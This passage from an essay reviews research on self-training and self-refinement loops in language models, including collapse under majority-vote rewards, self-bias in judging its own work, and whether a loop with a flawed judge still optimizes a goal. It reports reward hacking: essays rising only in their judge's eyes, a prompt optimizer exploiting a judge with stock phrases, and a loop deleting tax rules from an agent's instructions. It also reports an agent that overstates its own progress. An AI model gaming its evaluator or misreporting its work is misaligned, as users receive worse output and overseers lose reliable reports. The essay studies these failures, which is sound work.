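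They also took all the labels from the original model and never updated them, which made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, however, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that true answers would give. Step 4 also needs the loop to use any improvement in the model's judgement, and fixed labels prevent this.

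Ding tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. This prevented the most visible form of collapse, in which the small network gives the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another arbitrary rule that used both answers equally.

Performance can also rise and then fall when the model does not assign its own rewards. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, with a grader's verdict on each program as the reward. In one long run, the share of problems solved rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The same pattern appeared in series of shorter runs. A different training algorithm and a rule for stopping early each improved the final result, but neither reliably prevented a late fall.

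Some of the instability in self-training may therefore come from the training method. The method cannot explain every case, because training on true answers kept raising accuracy on DAPO after training on votes had begun to fail. External rewards also make failure easier to detect. In Lin's runs, the reward fell along with performance, so a program could notice the problem and return to the best earlier version. When a model collapses while training on its own votes, the reward stays high. Even in Lin's successful runs, though, the gains did not carry over to a separate set of harder problems.

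### Losing the answers that a later round would need

Training on votes can also narrow the range of a model's answers before accuracy falls, as Song and colleagues' filtering did. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (*Evolving Language Models without Labels*, 2025) measured this loss of variety and tried to prevent it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a standard set of mathematics problems. The table shows its results on two years of AIME, the high-school contest that Jain also used.

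| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, any of 16 right | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 12.1% | 23.2% | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| Majority vote with rewards for variety | 20.7% | 47.6% | 17.5% | 39.9% |

Training on votes slightly raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced the share of problems that the model could solve in 16 attempts. The effect was extreme when the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 themselves. It then scored 16.7% with either one attempt or 16, so it always solved the same five problems and never solved the other 25. This is the end point that He and colleagues' theorem predicts.

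The loss matters most on problems where the majority answer is wrong, because a later round would need one of the other answers to correct it. In another run, Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one response to such problems was right. The figure fell from 45% at step 40 to 38% at step 105.

Their remedy keeps the majority vote but also rewards unusual reasoning. A response that agrees with the majority gets a reward between 0.5 and 1, and one that disagrees gets between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher for responses whose reasoning differs from the others'. Since agreeing always earns more than disagreeing, the model has no reason to disagree just to be different. The training also includes a bonus for keeping several possible next words likely, and it lets rare but highly rewarded responses gain probability faster. Among problems where the majority answer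 was wrong, these changes raised the share with at least one correct response from 45% to 56%.

These results are among the strongest evidence that self-training can build new ability. The AIME problems are harder than most of the training problems, and the model solved more of them in 16 attempts each after training than before. But the untrained model might solve the same problems given many more attempts. The remedy also made responses longer, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems. Training on true answers can also reduce variety. When Zhou and colleagues added the same remedy to that kind of training, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved in 16 attempts rose by 12.7 percentage points.

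### Training on a verdict instead of a vote

He and colleagues also tried a reward that depends on a model checking its own work. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Two small Qwen models wrote solutions to 4,000 such puzzles. Each model was then given a second prompt to judge whether each of its solutions was correct, and its verdict was used as the reward.

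Both models ended with much higher accuracy than versions trained on confidence. Their verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the models found wrong solutions that passed their own check. The verdicts then recovered while true performance continued to rise. A version of the smaller model that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version succeeded with only one.

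The researchers class this reward as external, along with proof checkers, program tests and the trained verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2. They classify rewards by what determines them. A vote or a confidence score depends on which answers the model already prefers. But a reward for correct arithmetic can favour an answer the model considered unlikely, because the result of a sum depends only on the numbers.

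A program would do the arithmetic without error, but here the model did it and sometimes got it wrong. No information came from outside the model, so the loop was closed, and its success is more relevant to step 4 than the label "external" suggests. It shows that a closed loop can avoid collapse for at least one training run if its reward comes from a check that the model can mostly carry out. It doesn't show how far the method extends, because the researchers did not test harder puzzles and Countdown is an unusually favourable case. Checking a Countdown solution stays easy even when finding one becomes much harder, whereas longer proofs are harder both to find and to check.

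### Logic puzzles and an oracle

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* provides the most direct comparison between a model's own judgement and an oracle. It uses puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out from people's statements who is a knight and who is a knave. Puzzles with more people are harder, so the researchers could train models on small puzzles and test them on larger ones.

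The model, from Google's Gemma 3 family, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. If enough of the verdicts agreed, the program labelled the solution right or wrong. Otherwise, it discarded the solution. It then trained the model to prefer the solutions labelled right. In another version, the model criticised and revised its solutions, and the program trained the model to prefer an accepted revision to the rejected attempt before it. For the oracle comparison, a program labelled the solutions using the true answers.

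| Model and training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| 4B, own judgement, two stages | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| 4B, oracle, two stages | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |
| 12B, before training | 77.7% | 51.9% | 24.4% | 47.5% |
| 12B, own judgement with revision, one stage | 84.8% | 58.7% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
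| 12B, oracle, one stage | 86.8% | 60.3% | 27.0% | 53.6% |

The two-stage training used puzzles with two or three people, then puzzles with four or five. The one-stage training used only the smallest puzzles.

Trained on its own judgement, the 4-billion-parameter model gained about 62% as much as it did with the oracle. Three successive rounds of training on the smallest puzzles raised its average to 40.7%, 43.3% and then 44.1%, so the third round added less than the second. In another test, a first stage with the oracle raised the model to 46.6%. A second stage based on its own judgement then added at most 1.4 points, while a second stage with the oracle added 6.7. Self-training therefore helped least once the model had improved, whereas a compounding loop needs gains to grow as the model improves.

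After one stage of training, the 12-billion-parameter model came within a point of the oracle, which supports the optimists' claim that larger models need less outside help. But the oracle's lead over the smaller model grew from 5.9 points after one stage to 8.5 after two, and the larger model might also have fallen further behind if training had continued.

The results on puzzles with six to eight people best show how well the gains carry over to harder problems, because no model trained on puzzles of that size. Self-training doubled the 4B model's accuracy on them, but the oracle raised it considerably further. For the 12B model, self-training and the oracle gave almost the same result, and neither added much more than three points. Better judgement would therefore have helped the 12B model little. The larger limit was how much any model could learn about big puzzles from small ones.

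The researchers also checked whether self-training let the model find solutions it could not find before. Self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt, but the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed largely the same. Most of the progress on larger puzzles therefore probably came from solutions the model could already produce occasionally. On puzzles so large that it never produces a right answer, the model would have no right answer to select.

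Gains were smaller outside the puzzles. After the 4B model trained on its own judgements of 20,000 general reasoning problems, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a mathematics test and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. Many of the training problems asked for proofs or explanations, which no program could mark, so the researchers could not tell whether the gains were small because the model judged answers poorly or because the training problems were too different from the tests.

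## Whether a loop with a poor checker still pursues a goal

Poor self-checking counts against steps 3 and 4 of the argument, which say that a loop keeps its better outputs and that gains add up. Step 5 raises a different issue. A loop that makes little progress on what its user asked for might still make progress towards something else. Three properties are easy to confuse here:

- consistent selection: the loop reliably keeps outputs that score higher on some criterion, whatever the criterion is;
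- success at the task: the outputs it keeps also serve the user's purpose;
- steady improvement: each round leaves the work better than the round before.

A goal-directed optimizer needs only consistent selection. Weak self-verification is evidence against the other two properties but not this one, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time. If a loop always kept the longer of two drafts, its checker would be useless, but its drafts would still get longer. On this view, a loop with a flawed judge optimizes for the judge's verdict instead of the task. Collapse under self-assigned rewards fits this description, since the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

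### Essays that pleased only one judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on 23 college application essays, with GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human annotators scored every version against the same rubric without seeing the earlier ones. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where the annotators also saw continued improvement. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

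The judge's standard probably shifted as the conversation went on, which makes it doubtful that the loop was optimizing for a flawed judgement. When a separate copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays one at a time, without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the essays had not come to suit the way the model scores essays in general. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different amounts of the conversation history. A rising score shows consistent selection only if the criterion stays the same while the outputs come closer to meeting it.

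### A growing preference for the model's own text

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran a loop that did reject revisions. Six models revised their own work for up to ten rounds, and a new version replaced the old one only if the model scored it higher. The researchers measured how much each model overrated its work:

self-bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

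GPT-4 and Gemini translated Yoruba into English and revised their work over ten rounds. Both the models and a human rater scored the translations on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4's self-bias, the amount by which its scores exceeded the human's, rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. The rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. Two revisions later it gave its translation a perfect score, while the human score was the same as at the start.

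Some growth in self-bias is normal for any noisy judge, because a draft that gets a lucky score is more likely to be kept. Suppose that a score is the draft's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve. Then, on average:

rise in quality = rise in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, selecting drafts that score two points higher raises quality by one point and overrating by one point. A judge that accurate would still have improved the translations. They did not improve, so the models' scores must have contained very little information about which revisions were better.

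The scores were not simply random, though. The text became more fluent and easier to understand in every round. Xu and colleagues also had three models paraphrase 100 translations by another system, and the models tended to treat their paraphrases as improvements even though most were worse than the originals. This suggests that the models have a fairly stable preference for their own style, which consistent selection requires.

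Overrating drafts does no harm by itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score. It ranks drafts exactly as a perfect judge would, so selecting by its scores works just as well. A judge's errors cause trouble when they favour some drafts over others and the model can produce the favoured drafts.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and in both the problem was weaker in stronger models. In Xu and colleagues' tests of Llama 2, self-bias levelled off after five rounds in the largest version but kept growing in the smaller ones.

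### Tests on the models of 2026

The problem persists. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent built on a frontier model to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as text length and the number of steps in the form. The researchers varied only the rule for keeping the agent's changes. Each row of the table averages three runs of six rounds, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

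| Changes the loop keeps | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end | Improvements kept | Other changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those the agent says are improvements | 95 | 77 | 100% | 100% |
| Those a stronger model approves after reading the files | 100 | 87 | 63% | 40% |
| Those that raise measured sign-ups | 113 | 113 | 100% | 0% |

The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes did not raise sign-ups. A loop that relied on the agent's own assessment therefore kept every change, whether or not it helped. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds and then fell to 91 as the agent added testimonials and other plausible extras.

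The stronger model did select, though not very well, accepting 5 of 8 improvements and 4 of 10 other changes, a difference that could easily be chance. One improvement it rejected was removing email verification, because it reasoned that this would only add unverified sign-ups. Many site owners would agree, so its criterion was partly different, not simply worse. On a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check by reading the page, the same model made no mistakes.

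The clearest case of a loop pursuing the wrong criterion comes from commercial use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops in which one model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another and keeps the version that scores best. In one of them, an agent looked for faults in documents and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizing model began to wrap every explanation in stock phrases that the judge scored highly, although nothing in the loop's history had pointed it to this weakness. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding faults did not change.

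Another of these loops did damage. A software bug had labelled a faulty agreement as acceptable, so the agent lost marks for correctly reporting that tax clauses were missing. The loop responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions. These cases show that a loop can keep selecting consistently while failing at the task, and that this can be worse than not selecting. They are one engineer's observations of his own systems, mostly from single runs on small sets of cases, so they do not show how common such failures are.

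### When selection is too weak to count

The opposing argument is that many of these loops drift rather than pursue a goal. Almost any process maximizes something if an observer can choose the description afterwards. A stone rolling downhill minimizes its height, and a stalled revision loop maximizes the similarity between successive drafts. If those count as optimizers, calling a system an optimizer no longer helps predict what it will do.

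*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the best-known example of stalling. In 144 sequences, three models revised their answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks ten times. Half of the sequences included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup. In the other half, the amount of text changed per round fell by 55% from the first rounds to the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or declined slightly. The models changed 28% more text in the round after a check than in the round before it.

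The experiment supports less than the paper's title suggests. DeVilling's main measure, edit distance, measures how much the wording changes, not whether the answer improves, so a loop that had found the right answer would also appear to stall. The rebound may only mean that the models included the result of the check in their text. DeVilling instructed the models not to add new information in the unchecked rounds, which makes stalling more likely. Many sequences still did not fully stall, and only 9 of the 24 unchecked sequences from GPT-4o-mini fell below DeVilling's main threshold. All three models were small models from 2024.

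More importantly for step 5, every revision in this loop replaced the one before, so the loop did no selection. Its results are therefore evidence about repeated rewriting, and a loop that can reject a revision may behave differently. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reports that revision alone improved answers inconsistently. Results were better, with a win rate of up to 72.5%, when a language model judged each revision and stopped the process if it was worse.

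Whether a model's verdicts are steady enough to count as a criterion is a separate question. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), models preferred their revised answers to the previous versions only about 54% of the time. A perfect judge would produce the same figure if 54% of the revisions were improvements, so it doesn't show that the models chose at random. Asking for the same verdict repeatedly is more informative. Song and colleagues found that larger models mostly pass that test, but Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a model's standard can shift from one answer to the next.

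The difference between an unsteady judge and a mistaken one can be put in numbers. Suppose that a loop draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi cites a limit on how far this can shift the loop's outputs away from what the model would have written anyway:

shift ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For ten drafts the limit is 1.4 nats, or about two bits. If the scores are pure chance, the shift is zero, because choosing at random does not change the distribution of drafts. A judge that makes systematic mistakes still selects consistently, so one that always preferred the draft with the most commas could come close to the limit, just as a perfect judge could.

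A defender of the drift argument can reply that two bits of selection over a draft's wording change nothing important. One reader of Veedrac's post similarly proposed that if the world still looks fairly normal, nothing has been optimized very hard, and Veedrac agreed. But by that standard, a chess program that beats every human player hardly optimizes at all, since its moves affect only the board. So although the standard is a good measure of danger, it is a poor test of whether a process has a goal.

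A more useful test is whether an observer can name the criterion before the loop runs, and whether the outputs then move further towards it than they would have without selection. Wahi's loop with the stock phrases passes, because its criterion was the judge's pass rate and that rate more than tripled. DeVilling's loop and the one that relied on the agent's word fail, because neither selected anything.

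### Agency and optimization power

The loop that accepted the agent's claims still raised sign-ups from 33 to 77, which is hard to call drift. The gain came entirely from the agent's proposals. A model that proposes good changes has in effect done some of the selecting before the loop checks them, so a system with a useless checker can still pursue a goal.

This bears on a dispute in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* about whether agency is independent of optimization power. One reader summarized the post as claiming that it is, and Veedrac accepted the summary. Another commenter called the claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, and thought it seemed plausible only at a very high level of abstraction. Veedrac replied that finding good steps for a plan is different from carrying the plan out or wanting it carried out, and that agency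 mostly measures the last two. He conceded that a system with no inclination to act on the world is less ready to optimize it.

Park and Choi's results partly support both sides. The agent and its tools were the same in every run, and 56% of its changes failed to help under each of the three acceptance rules. The ability to propose changes can therefore be separated from the rule for accepting them, as Veedrac's distinction requires. But the agent finished with 77 sign-ups under one rule and 113 under another, and the better rule worked only because the loop made changes and measured their effects. In practice, how much a system can optimize depends on how it acts and observes as well as on its ideas, which is close to the critic's point.

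### Ten rounds on a report that nobody reads

Suppose that a user tells an agent to improve a report and leaves it alone for ten rounds. In each round the agent makes one change, and a second call to the model decides whether to keep it. Let p be the share of changes that are real improvements, a the share of those that the judge keeps, and b the share of harmful changes that it keeps. If all changes matter equally, the expected result of a round is:

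net improvement = p × a − (1 − p) × b

For Park and Choi's stronger judge, p is roughly 44%, a is 63% and b is 40%. Over ten rounds, the judge would keep about five changes and record them all as improvements, but only nearly three would be real improvements and just over two would be harmful. The net gain would be about half an improvement. Keeping every change would leave the report slightly worse than before, while using a perfect judge would yield more than four improvements.

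The loop probably selects drafts consistently. The user could test this by showing fresh copies of the model the first and tenth drafts in random order, without the history. If the copies reliably choose the tenth, the loop has moved the report towards the model's preferences. If they show no preference, the five recorded improvements reflect only chance or a shifting standard.

Whether the agent improves the report depends on what is wrong with it. The wording will probably become smoother, as the translations did. The agent may also find mistakes visible on the page, such as a total that doesn't match its table. It can't discover that a source was wrong or that the intended readers needed a different report, and it may approve changes that make those problems worse.

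Steady improvement is the least likely of the three. The agent will tend to make the most obvious improvements first, so p falls as the work goes on. With these acceptance rates, the net result turns negative once p drops below b/(a + b), or about 39%. After that, the loop would keep recording improvements while the report got worse.

An outside reader could prevent this without explaining anything. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had been accepted, and not how many sign-ups it had gained or lost, the agent averaged 110 sign-ups instead of 113.
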